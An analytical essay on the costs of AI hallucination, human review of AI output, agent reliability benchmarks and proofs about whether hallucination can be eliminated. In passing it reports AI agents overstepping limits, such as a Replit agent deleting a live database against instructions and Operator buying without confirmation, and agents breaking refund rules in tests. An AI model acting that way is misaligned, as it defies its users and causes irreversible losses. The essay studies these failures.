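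An AI that sometimes declines to answer can also save money. If it declines half of the tasks and a person does those instead, the firm wastes $10 on each refusal. If each hallucination loses the firm $2,000, the break-even hallucination rate on the tasks the AI does answer falls only from 12.5% to 12%, although the firm gives up about half of the possible saving. The refusals also show the firm which contracts need a lawyer.

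### Losses that the average hides

$L$ is an average, and a few disasters can account for most of it. Suppose that 999 errors in 1,000 cost $2,000 each and the other one costs $10 million. The average is then about $12,000, and the break-even error rate is 4.6% instead of 12.5%. But a firm that estimated $L$ from its last 300 errors would have a 74% chance of seeing no disaster, so it would probably still believe the limit was 12.5%. If it adopted an AI with that error rate, it would lose an average of about $950 per task compared with keeping its staff.

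The formula also assumes that an AI's error costs the same as a person's. If it does not, with $L_h$ for the loss from a human error and $L_a$ for the loss from an AI error, the condition becomes

$$e < \frac{hL_h + w - c}{L_a}.$$

$L_a$ may be larger, because firms put their checks where people tend to go wrong and may miss an error in an unexpected place. The wrong Japanese figures in Evans's sample report, for example, were easy to miss. If human errors cost $2,000 on average and AI errors $10,000, the limit falls to 2.5%, and the AI has to be more accurate than the person it replaces.

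Liability can have the same effect. A company may be able to recover part of a loss from an outside adviser or the adviser's insurer, but it may have no such claim when its own AI makes the mistake. If it would recover 80% of a $2,000 loss from an adviser and nothing from an AI supplier, the limit falls from 12.5% to 10.1%. The effect is modest because advisers always charge for this protection. An adviser who took on 80% of a 3% chance of losing $100,000 would need to charge $2,400 for the risk alone, and that fee would make the AI more attractive again. An AI supplier could also sell the same protection for a higher price.

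Even if an AI would save money, a firm may keep a licensed professional because the law requires one to sign a document or because a regulator can punish a professional who relied on a machine. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) uses a theoretical model to predict that highly regulated industries will keep human oversight longer and that substitution will begin in roles with few compliance duties. It also predicts that firms will adopt AI in sudden jumps. A break-even rule would produce jumps too, since a small improvement that takes an AI past the break-even point makes it worth using on every task of that kind.

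Errors that occur together are a different problem, because they can ruin a firm without changing its average loss. A model that misreads a common form of words may misread it in every contract that contains it. If a firm processes $n$ tasks and any two errors have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the total number of errors is

$$n\,e(1-e)\,[1+(n-1)\rho].$$

With 10,000 tasks, a 3% error rate and independent errors, the firm expects 300 errors with a standard deviation of about 17, so it will nearly always see between 250 and 350. If the errors have a correlation of 0.01, the standard deviation rises to about 171, and a year with more than 600 errors would not be unusual. In the extreme case, one shared fault has a 3% chance of spoiling all 10,000 tasks. At $2,000 per error, the expected loss is $600,000 in all three cases, but in the extreme case the firm loses either nothing or $20 million.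 The break-even formula gives the same result for all three, even though a firm with $5 million in reserves could not cover a $20 million loss from them.

People make correlated errors too, for example when a whole office copies the same faulty template. A firm that replaces many people with one model probably has more correlated errors, although once it finds a shared fault it can correct it everywhere at once. Correlation is therefore a good reason to introduce an AI gradually and keep checking samples of its work, but a weaker reason to wait for an AI that never errs.

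### Adding a reviewer

Firms do not have to choose between a person working alone and an AI that nobody checks. Suppose a review costs $v$, catches a share $d$ of the errors, and each error it catches costs $r$ to repair. The AI's work then costs

$$c + v + e\,d\,r + e(1-d)L$$

per task. Without review, it costs $c + eL$. Subtracting one from the other shows that the review pays when

$$v < e\,d\,(L-r).$$

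The right-hand side is the loss that the average review prevents. If an uncaught error costs $2,000, a repair costs $100 and the reviewer catches 80% of errors, a firm should pay up to $152 for a review when the AI errs 10% of the time, but no more than $7.60 when it errs 0.5% of the time.

The table below compares the three arrangements when a review costs $60 and the other figures stay the same.

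| AI error rate | Loss per error | Person alone | AI, no review | AI with review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $2,000 | $260 | $210 | $118 |
| 1% | $2,000 | $260 | $30 | $75 |
| 10% | $100,000 | $3,200 | $10,010 | $2,078 |
| 1% | $100,000 | $3,200 | $1,010 | $271 |

In the third row, the AI is far too unreliable to use without review, but with review it is still cheaper than the person. The reviewer catches four errors in five, so only 2% of tasks reach the client with a mistake, compared with 3% from the person. When losses are very large, the AI's error rate before review must be below about $h/(1-d)$, which is 15% here, for reviewed AI to be cheaper than the person. The comparison is a little unfair to the person, because a firm can review human work too. If it already does, $h$ should be the error rate after that review.

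The table also shows that an AI can beat the person and still not be ready to work unsupervised. Review is worthwhile until the error rate falls below $v/[d(L-r)]$, which is about 3.9% for losses of $2,000. An AI with an error rate between 3.9% and 12.5% would beat the unaided person without review, but the firm does better still by keeping a reviewer. With losses of $100,000, review pays until the error rate falls to about 0.075%, or one error in 1,300 tasks. That limit is more than forty times stricter than the 3.2% needed to match the person. Cost alone therefore supports the weaker claim about hallucination, that nobody should leave a system unsupervised where errors are costly.

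A firm also has to know the error rate, which it can learn only by checking a lot of work. Lijo applies a standard statistical rule. If an auditor finds no errors in $k$ drafts, the firm can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below $1 - 0.05^{1/k}$. Showing that an AI is below the 3.9% limit takes about 75 error-free drafts, and showing that it is below 0.075% takes about 4,000, all on the same kind of task. Few firms will have that many comparable contracts, so they may keep paying for review after it has stopped being worth the money.

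A fixed $v$ and $d$ are a simplification, because a reviewer can choose how long to look. In Lijo's model, a reviewer who spends $V$ minutes finds an existing error with probability $1-\exp(-V/\kappa)$, where $\kappa$ is the average time needed to find one. Another minute is worth spending as long as it saves more than a minute of trouble later, or

$$e\exp(-V/\kappa)\cdot\frac{L-r}{\kappa} > 1,$$

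with $L$ and $r$ now in minutes. A careful reviewer therefore stops when the share of drafts that still contain an undiscovered error has fallen to $\kappa/(L-r)$. If an error takes 5 minutes to find, 10 to repair and 600 to deal with after it has reached the client, that share is about 0.85%.

This result does not depend on the AI's own error rate. If the AI gets 10% of drafts wrong, the reviewer should spend about 12 minutes on each draft, and if it gets 2% wrong, about 4 minutes. In both cases, the client receives a faulty draft 0.85% of the time. Until the AI is good enough to need no checking, fewer hallucinations make the work faster but not more accurate. Lijo presents the result as a prediction, and it holds only approximately under other assumptions about how quickly reviewers find errors.

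The benefit also depends on the reviewer having a realistic idea of how often the AI fails. With the same figures, a reviewer who thinks a very unreliable AI errs ten times less often than it does will finish each task about 12 minutes sooner, but the extra errors leave the firm 33.5 minutes worse off overall. Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer that checked briefs of nine figures against company filings. When he told it that the drafter erred ten times less often than it really did, it checked seven fewer figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs. When told the true rate, it let none through. The experiment did not test human reviewers, who may fail in other ways. The length of real reviews has to be measured, and in a test by Patwardhan and colleagues, grading a single comparison took over an hour on average.

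### A firm that checks everything

Xu, Hou and colleagues (2025) apply the cost argument to a whole firm in *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy*. In their model, junior workers handle problems up to a certain difficulty and senior experts help with the rest. More knowledgeable juniors earn higher wages but ask for help less often, so the firm looks for the cheapest mix of junior knowledge and expert help.

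An AI then takes over the easier problems. It gets each of them wrong with probability $e$, which the paper calls the hallucination rate, although it covers any incorrect output. Xu and colleagues assume that a mistake could cost far more than the task is worth, for example by damaging the firm's reputation, so the firm has a junior check every output. They call this automation, but a person approves all the work, so it is closer to assistance. Checking takes time $t_v$ and redoing a wrong answer takes time $t_r$, both as a share of the time needed to do the task by hand. The AI saves labour when

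$$t_v + e\,t_r < 1 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad e < \frac{1-t_v}{t_r}.$$

In one of the paper's numerical examples, checking the AI's output takes half as long as doing the task, and redoing the task takes 0.8 times as long. The firm should then adopt the AI if it gets fewer than 62.5% of tasks wrong. The limit is so high because the juniors catch every mistake ($d = 1$ in the review formula), so an error wastes their time but never reaches a client. If some errors got through, and each could cost far more than the task, the tolerable rate would be much lower.

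The limit also depends heavily on how long checking takes. If checking takes 90% as long as doing the work, the limit drops to 12.5%. If checking takes as long as the work itself, the limit drops to zero, and even an AI that never made a mistake would save no labour while the firm kept checking its work. Evans's complaint about verifying every number in a table is about this checking time, and a lower hallucination rate would help only if it led the firm to check less.

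The 62.5% figure holds only while the AI works on problems that the existing juniors could have solved. For harder problems, the firm has to hire people who know enough to judge the output, and their higher wages lower the acceptable error rate. A more capable AI may therefore have to be more reliable before it pays, because fewer people can check its work.

In the model, a firm that uses AI this way employs fewer juniors but chooses more knowledgeable ones. Suppose the AI takes over half of the tasks and gets 10% of them wrong, with the same checking and repair times as before. The firm then needs 79 juniors for every 100 it had. If the AI made no mistakes but the firm kept checking, it would still need 75. Nearly all of the remaining work on the AI's tasks is checking, so eliminating hallucination would reduce the number of jobs much less than ending the checks would.

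The result reverses when the AI helps juniors with problems that would otherwise be too hard for them. Juniors cannot check answers they could not have worked out, so the experts have to. If a consultation takes an expert time $t_c$, the firm should adopt the AI when $e < 1 - t_v/t_c$. It can then hire less knowledgeable juniors, and even less knowledgeable ones if the AI is more reliable. In both arrangements, as the AI becomes more capable, the number of juniors per expert first falls and then rises, so demand for senior staff can hold steady or even grow for a time.

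These predictions depend heavily on how the model divides the work. In the first version of the paper, from May 2025, Xu and colleagues put more weight on a general decline in the knowledge firms would require of workers. They also found that mandatory review could discourage adoption when errors were rare and checking was expensive, and encourage it when errors were common and checking was cheap. In the March 2026 version, they separate four ways of using AI and find that firms need more knowledgeable juniors in only one of them, where AI does the juniors' work and juniors check it. They also acknowledge that compliance rules, liability and existing expertise may keep a firm from choosing the cheapest arrangement.

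## The case that reliability as a whole is what automation needs

The break-even calculation gives an AI a single error rate. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University argue in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that a firm needs to know much more before it lets an agent act alone. An agent may succeed at a task one day and fail at it the next. It may misunderstand a reworded request, give no sign of which jobs it got wrong, or do serious damage when it fails. The researchers say little about hallucination itself, but their argument implies that it is one symptom of a wider lack of reliability, and that eliminating it would not be enough for automation.

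Some of the incidents they describe involve false statements. Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline refused to pay, and a Canadian tribunal held it responsible for what the chatbot had told him. Other failures required no false statement. A coding agent from Replit deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser on a person's behalf, made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

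### Measuring the four dimensions

The researchers split consistency, robustness, predictability and safety into twelve measures, each on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is best.

Consistency covers whether repeated runs of a task end the same way, follow the same steps and use similar amounts of time and money. To measure consistency of outcomes, the researchers give each task the score introduced earlier, $(2\hat p_t-1)^2$, where $\hat p_t$ is the share of runs that succeed, and average it over all tasks.

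Suppose an agent attempts four contract reviews five times each and succeeds 5, 4, 3 and 0 times. The reviews score 1, 0.36, 0.04 and 1 for consistency, so the agent's outcome consistency is the average, 0.60. It succeeded in 12 of 20 runs, so its accuracy is also 60%. An agent that always solved the same 60% of tasks would be equally accurate but perfectly consistent. In the researchers' example, an airline's agent approves the same refund request in three attempts out of five. It would treat customers in identical situations differently, and could do so without inventing anything.

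Robustness is an agent's accuracy under altered conditions divided by its normal accuracy. An agent that solves 50% of tasks as originally worded and 40% of the reworded versions scores 0.8.

To measure calibration, which is part of predictability, the researchers group tasks into bands by the agent's stated confidence. For each band $b$, they take the gap between the average confidence $s_b$ and the share of tasks the agent got right, $a_b$. They weight each gap by $w_b$, the band's share of all tasks, and subtract the total from 1:

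$$\text{calibration} = 1-\sum_b w_b\,|a_b-s_b|.$$

Suppose an agent is 90% confident about ten tasks and gets seven right, and 60% confident about ten others and gets five right. The gaps between its confidence and its accuracy are 0.2 and 0.1. Each group has half the tasks, so the calibration score is $1-(0.5\times0.2+0.5\times0.1)=0.85$.

A good calibration score can still be of little use. An agent that is 60% confident about everything and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not help anyone find the mistakes. The researchers therefore also measure *discrimination*, the chance that an agent was more confident about a randomly chosen success than about a randomly chosen failure. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. For a firm deciding what to automate, discrimination may matter more than calibration. If an agent's confidence ranks its work well, the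 firm can accept the half it is most confident about and send the rest to people, even if the agent is consistently overconfident.

The safety score combines how often an agent breaks a rule with how much harm that could do:

$$R_{\text{Saf}} = 1-\Pr(\text{violation})\times E[\text{severity}\mid\text{violation}].$$

The researchers leave safety out of their overall reliability score, which averages the other three dimensions, because an average would hide rare disasters. They rate the severity of a violation as 0.25 if low, 0.5 if medium and 1 if high. Suppose an agent scores 0.80 on each of the other dimensions and commits a high-severity violation, such as deleting a client's records, in 1% of tasks. Its safety score would be 0.99, and the average of all four dimensions would be 0.8475. An agent with the same other scores that never did any harm would average 0.85, so this average would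 barely distinguish the two.

Reporting safety separately only partly solves this problem, because the safety score is itself an average and a score of 0.99 still looks reassuring. A firm would also want to know how many severe violations there were and what each one involved.

### The test

The Princeton team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, dating from March 2024 to May 2026, on two sets of tasks. The first consisted of 165 GAIA questions, which require an agent to browse the web, work with files and reason through several steps to reach a short answer. The second came from τ-bench, in which an agent serves simulated airline customers and must follow the airline's policies when it changes bookings or issues refunds. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the team used only the 26 verified tasks.

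According to the paper, each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also gave it five paraphrases of each instruction, with the typos and abbreviations of real users. In separate runs they changed date formats and the names of data fields, or made the agent's tools fail. After each task they asked the agent how confident it was, from 0 to 100. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, then checked the record of the run for broken rules.

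The final version of the study corrects two problems in the first. Some agents could find GAIA's answers in a file on their own system or on websites that hosted copies of the test. The original consistency formula also scored every task with mixed results as zero, which made agents look less consistent than they were.

### What improved

The table shows six of the models in order of release, with scores averaged over both sets of tasks. The figures come from Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard.

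| Model | Accuracy | Overall reliability | Outcome consistency | Calibration | Discrimination | Robustness to rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | 16.7% | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | 62.2% | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 46.7% | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 79.1% | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
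| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 71.1% | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (May 2026) | 80.0% | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.90 |

Calibration improved the most. Claude 3 Haiku's stated confidence was wrong by an average of about 64 percentage points, and GPT-5.5's by about 11.

Agents also became much better at following rules. On the airline tasks, Claude 3 Haiku broke at least one rule in 64% of runs and GPT-5.2 in 5%, according to Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. But the remaining violations were nearly as serious as before. Their average severity fell only from 0.70 to about 0.63, which is still worse than medium. The most common violations were financial, such as refunding the wrong amount. The sample of GPT-5.2 violations is also very small. The published percentages fit three runs per task,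 not the five the paper describes, which would make GPT-5.2's 5% just four runs.

Consistency improved less, though the trend is hard to interpret. GPT-5.5 was far more accurate than GPT-5.2 but hardly more consistent. It scored 0.60 for consistency on GAIA, so it got mixed results on at least 40% of the questions. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order, and the cost of a task varied widely between runs. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models have more ways to approach a task and so vary more.

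An agent can also be consistent because it nearly always fails. Princeton University's *Benchmark*, the dashboard's page on GAIA, gives Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 3.5 Flash the same outcome consistency, 0.84, although the first answered 12.9% of questions correctly and the second 79.2%. A flat trend in consistency can therefore hide a change from failing consistently to succeeding consistently, which would matter a great deal to an employer. It is fairer to compare models that both solve most tasks, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 0.81 for consistency, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 0.69 a year earlier. So the claim that consistency has barely improved is more convincing for OpenAI's recent models than for Google's.

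The discrimination results are the most discouraging for anyone who hopes models will flag their own errors. On GAIA, calibration rose from 0.63 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 0.79 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, while discrimination fell from 0.77 to 0.57. The newer model's confidence was a better guide to how often it would succeed overall, but a poor guide to which answers were wrong. Progress may partly explain this, if the newer model avoids the failures that were easiest to recognise. Discrimination generally improved on the airline tasks, but accepting only an agent's most confident answers still made little difference for most models and helped modestly for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7.

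Rewording the instructions made some models much less accurate. When GAIA questions were rewritten to look like something a hurried user might type, Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 47% correct to about 32%, keeping only 69% of its accuracy. Gemini 3.5 Flash kept 88% of its accuracy. The effect was smaller on the airline tasks, probably because an agent there has fewer possible actions and a slight misreading is less likely to lead it to the wrong ones.

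Most agents coped well when their tools failed, but the test may have been easier than it sounds. The researchers introduced faults into 20% of tool calls. In their published pseudocode, however, the testing program itself retries each faulty call up to three times, with a 30%, then 50%, then 70% chance of success. If the real program did the same, only about one fault in ten reached the agent, or about 2% of all calls.

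The researchers describe the overall gain in reliability as small. From the first row of the table to the last, the reliability score rises from 0.69 to 0.85, while accuracy rises from 17% to 80%. But reliability's gap to a perfect score shrank by about half in a little over two years. That is a substantial gain, even though accuracy improved faster.

### How much of this is hallucination

The study shows that agents have several faults that could remain even if hallucination were solved. It does not show how much work would still fail, because the researchers did not sort the failures by cause. For example, an agent that misquotes a refund policy on two runs out of five looks inconsistent, but the cause is hallucination.

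On GAIA, GPT-4o probably overlooked most of the cases in which a model presented a wrong answer as fact. The rules it checked included a ban on stating false information as fact or inventing information that the sources did not support, and it found almost no violations. Even Claude 3 Haiku, which got 87% of the answers wrong, passed in 99% of its runs, although a wrong answer presented as fact would normally break that rule. The low number of violations is therefore weak evidence that hallucination caused hardly any of the failures. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that using a language model as a judge brings its own reliability problems.

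The argument that ending hallucination would not be enough therefore rests more on logic and on incidents such as the deleted database than on the study's numbers. The logic and the incidents show that some agents would still be unsafe to leave unsupervised. Whether ending hallucination would be enough for most office work depends on why agents fail at professional tasks, which we can't learn from GAIA or the airline tasks.

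### Reliability and autonomy

The researchers think that how reliable an agent must be depends on how it is used. An inconsistent suggestion is usually just annoying when a person reads and approves the output, but it can result in a wrong refund or a lost file when the output takes effect immediately. They argue that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably otherwise may be a useful assistant and still be unacceptable for work that no one reviews.

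This is their explanation for why AI coding assistants spread rapidly despite making plenty of mistakes. Programmers reviewed the suggestions and rejected the bad ones. It probably also helped that a programmer can run the code to see whether it works, which a lawyer cannot do with a memo. The Replit incident shows what happens when the same kind of tool acts without review. A proposal to delete the database would have done no harm if it had needed someone's approval first.

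In *New Paper*, an essay about the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate how accurate an agent would have to be before unpredictable failures stopped mattering. For high-stakes autonomous work, they put the figure between 99.9% and 99.999%, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach it. They do not derive these numbers, but the cost argument gives a similar result in one case. In the earlier example, a firm that lost $100,000 per error would keep paying for human review until the AI made only one error in about 1,300 tasks, an accuracy of 99.92%. If each error lost the firm $2,000, review stopped being worthwhile at about 96%. The essay's range therefore applies only to high-stakes work and is not a general condition for automation.

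The researchers recommend that firms set minimum scores for consistency and safety before they move an agent from a trial to live use, much as regulators certify aircraft. They add that good scores would be necessary but not sufficient, because an agent could be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing a goal its user did not want.

The researchers recognise that the comparison with aircraft has limits. Engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a given time under given conditions. Aviation can aim for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours because people broadly agree on what counts as a failure and on the conditions in which an aircraft will fly. No such agreement exists for an agent that may encounter any web page or instruction. The scores measure how agents behaved in particular tests and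 are not failure rates that an insurer could use.

### Whether greater capability would be enough

A natural objection is that these faults will disappear as models improve, so reliability needs no separate work. An agent that always succeeds is also consistent, and if it is always certain, it is perfectly calibrated.

Rabanser and colleagues reply that this is true only at perfect accuracy, and that agents remain far from it on realistic tasks. Until then, two agents with the same accuracy can differ greatly in how usable they are. In the earlier cost example, a task cost $10 with an AI or $260 with a person, including the person's errors, and each AI error cost $2,000. Suppose two AIs are both 90% accurate. If the failures of one are unpredictable, the firm pays an average of $210 per task, which is $50 less than with a person. If the other always fails at the same recognisable kind of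 task, the firm can give those tasks to people and use the AI for the rest, at an average cost of $35, which is $225 less than with a person.

The reply shows that reliability is worth measuring, but not that it needs separate engineering, and the data offer some support for the objection. The four most accurate of the 15 agents also had the four highest reliability scores. The researchers chose their measures before running the experiments and designed them so that higher accuracy would not automatically raise them, so the pattern doesn't simply follow from how reliability was defined. Better training may be improving both. But an agent with 50% accuracy was as reliable overall as one with 62%, and the fall in discrimination among Google's models shows that a more capable model can be worse in a respect that matters for automation.

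In their essay, Rabanser and colleagues list ways they could be wrong. Their choice of measures is partly subjective. Another team might, for instance, leave out whether an agent follows the same steps each time, which matters to an auditor but not to a client who only needs the right answer. Consistency could even be a defect in brainstorming. The study also covers only two kinds of task, with one *scaffold* (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work) for each. It did not test products such as Claude Code, whose scaffolds might make the same models more dependable. The researchers also turned the randomness setting down to zero for models that allow it, so agents in ordinary use may be less consistent than these results suggest.

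They also concede that reliability can improve more slowly than accuracy and still not be improving slowly. If the trend in their first results continued linearly, agents would reach perfect reliability in about three years. They do not expect this, because they think that going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. If they are right, agents may soon be dependable enough for routine work where mistakes do little harm, but still need several more tenfold reductions in their failure rate before they are dependable enough for the most consequential decisions.

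## Whether hallucination can be eliminated

Several researchers have published proofs that hallucination is inevitable, while OpenAI says it is not. These claims conflict less than they seem to, because they address different systems and different questions. But the surest way to avoid hallucination is for the model to leave some questions unanswered, and then someone else has to do that work.

### How training produces false statements

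*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives the most developed account of the causes. It is the *Nature* version of the theory that OpenAI published in 2025. The account starts with *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that pretraining leads to false statements even if every sentence in the training text is true.

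They compare generating statements with sorting them. The sorter gets a mixture, half of it true statements of the kind found in the training text and half false statements picked at random, and has to say which are valid. Any language model can act as a sorter, because it gives every possible statement a probability. It accepts a statement if that probability is above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of plausible false statements, and rejects it otherwise. If the model sorts badly, it must also generate badly:

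$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{sort}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the share of the model's own statements that are false, $\text{err}_{\text{sort}}$ is its error rate as a sorter, and $|V|$ is the number of valid statements. The last term, $\delta$, measures calibration by comparing the total probability that the model gives to the statements it accepts with the share of the training text that they make up. This is different from the confidence stated in a model's answers. Pretraining pushes $\delta$ towards zero, because a model with a large $\delta$ could predict the text better just by scaling those probabilities up or down. When there are also many more ways to be wrong than right, the last two terms are small and the model's error rate is at least about twice its error rate as a sorter.

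The factor of two comes from how the sorter can fail. If it accepts a false statement, the model generates that statement with a probability above $1/|E|$, but the statement makes up only $1/(2|E|)$ of the mixture. If it rejects true statements, calibration requires the model to give the rejected group about as much total probability as the training text does. Each rejected true statement can have a probability of at most $1/|E|$, so most of the group's probability has to be on false statements.

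Suppose a model has to name the birthday of someone it has never read about, and it gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. One date is right and 364 are wrong. Every date falls just below the threshold of 1/364, so the sorter rejects them all and misclassifies the true half of the mixture, an error rate of 1/2. No date is above the threshold, so $\delta$ is zero. The bound is then $2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{364}$, or about 99.7%, almost exactly the model's real error rate of 364/365.

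### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues show that, for arbitrary facts such as birthdays, a pretrained model's hallucination rate should be at least roughly the share of those facts that appear exactly once in its training data. They build on a method of Alan Turing's, which estimates the chance that the next observation will be something new as the share of past observations that occurred only once.

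Suppose the training text states birthdays 100 million times, and 20 million of those statements are the only mention of that person's birthday. By Turing's estimate, about 20% of further questions of the same kind will concern people whose birthdays the model has never seen. Birthdays follow no pattern, so it will get nearly all of these wrong if it names a date. The full bound includes corrections for chance:

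$$\text{err} \ge s - \frac{2}{|E|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt N} - \delta,$$

where $s$ is the share of facts seen once, $N$ is the number of training examples and $|E|$ is 364. For a calibrated model, this gives 18% in the example. With only a million examples and the same share, it would give just 7.7%, so the simple rule needs a lot of data. Adding examples of "I don't know" to the training text would not solve the problem, since a calibrated model abstains only about as often as its training text does.

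Models rarely get country capitals wrong, which fits the theory, because the training text repeats them constantly. But invented references have been a prominent kind of hallucination, even though people usually mention a publication in several places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause is a poor model, one that stores titles less dependably than a database would. OpenAI's 2025 paper gives a simpler example of a poor model. DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in ten separate trials, perhaps because models process words in chunks, such as D, EEP, SEE and K. A reasoning model that spelled the word out letter by letter correctly counted one. The paper also lists other causes of error, including false statements in the training text, questions unlike those seen in training, and problems that take too much computation, the last of which was the basis of Sikka and Sikka's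 argument.

The result about facts seen once in training has little bearing on work based on source documents, such as the Crestview memo. If an agent invents a clause in that kind of work, it is more likely because it misunderstood the document or tends to guess.

### Scoring that rewards guessing

These bounds apply to models straight after pretraining. Further training can make them less calibrated in this sense and also more truthful. OpenAI points out that anyone could build a system that never hallucinates by combining a calculator with a database of questions and answers and having it reply "I don't know" to everything else. Santosh Vempala, who helped develop the theory, has said that later training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero.

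Kalai and colleagues say hallucination persists largely because of how developers test models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten influential tests they examined gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, might give "I don't know" 3 or 4 points out of 10, but give 5 or 6 to an otherwise fair answer that contains hallucinations.

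They also ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, first without mentioning scoring and then with the instruction to guess because only right answers would count.

| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, scoring not mentioned | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, scoring not mentioned | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
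| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

A developer who looked only at accuracy in the first two rows would prefer o4-mini, even though it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers as GPT-5-mini. When both models were told to guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate.

The proposed remedy is to penalise errors and tell the model the penalty in advance. A right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points, where $t$ is a chosen confidence threshold. A model with probability $p$ of being right should answer when

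$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} > 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > t.$$

With $t = 0.75$, a wrong answer loses 3 points. A model that is 60% sure would score $0.6 - 0.4 \times 3 = -0.6$ points on average by answering, so it should abstain. It should answer if the penalty is low enough.

| Threshold $t$ | Penalty for an error | Expected score when 60% sure | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
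| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

A firm could set the threshold from its own costs. In the earlier example, a person costs $260 per task and an AI error loses $2,000, so an AI's answer is worth having only if $(1-p) \times \$2{,}000$ is less than $260, where $p$ is the probability that the answer is correct. The AI therefore has to be more than 87% sure. If an error loses $100,000, the threshold rises to about 99.7%.

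So far, telling models the penalty for wrong answers has not been enough to make them abstain often enough. Kalai and colleagues told Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 the scoring rule before each question. The models generally abstained more as the penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four finished with negative scores, which is worse than if they had declined every question. Real users also rarely say how sure they want a model to be, so a model would have to infer the stakes.

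### Proofs that hallucination is inevitable

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) adapt a nineteenth-century argument by the mathematician Georg Cantor in *Hallucination is Inevitable*. They list all the models of some broad class and all possible questions, then suppose that the correct answer to question 1 differs from model 1's reply, the correct answer to question 2 differs from model 2's reply, and so on. Every model in the list is then wrong at least once. If the correct answer to each question $i$ instead differs from the replies of all the first $i$ models, model $k$ is wrong on question $k$ and every later question, which makes every model wrong infinitely often.

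The argument is valid, but it shows only that such a world is possible. It also counts any reply except the one correct answer as a hallucination. The researchers accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that their theorem does not cover models with outside knowledge, such as a search engine. They still conclude that nobody can use a language model automatically for safety-critical decisions without outside aids or human control. That may be good advice, but the theorem does not establish it, because it does not show how often a model would be wrong.

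*Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) uses a more natural question, whether a given program will ever stop running. Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can answer this for every program. The paper says a model must guess or refuse, "inevitably leading to hallucination", but a model that refuses hasn't made a false statement.

*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) explains that a model can fail on infinitely many questions and still fail very rarely, even if it never refuses to answer. Suppose people ask question 1 half of the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on without end. A model that answers only the first 20 questions correctly fails on infinitely many, but it gives a wrong answer only about once in a million times. If it replied "I don't know" to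 everything after question 20, it would never hallucinate. The same model's hallucinations can therefore be inevitable on some inputs if it has to answer, but rare in use and avoidable if it can abstain.

Suzuki and colleagues prove that enough correct training data can make hallucination as rare as anyone likes. The hypothetical system in their proof memorises questions and answers, and returns a blank for anything new. The data it needs grows exponentially with question length, and there are more than $10^{71}$ possible strings of 50 letters and spaces. The researchers intend their proof only as a reply to the proofs that hallucination is inevitable, so it is not evidence that real models will reach a particular error rate.

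Their proof also assumes that future questions come from the same source as the training data. Bowen Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, objects that this isn't guaranteed in the real world. He thinks developers can correct a model that gets something in its training data wrong, but cannot prevent every mistake when it applies what it has learned to new cases. A second model that checks the first has the same problem. He argues that a model shouldn't abstain from everything new, because a system that has learned that $1+1=2$ and that doubling a number means adding it to itself should be able to work out $1 \times 2$. His argument rules out a guarantee that a model will never make mistakes, but human professionals can't guarantee that about their own work either.

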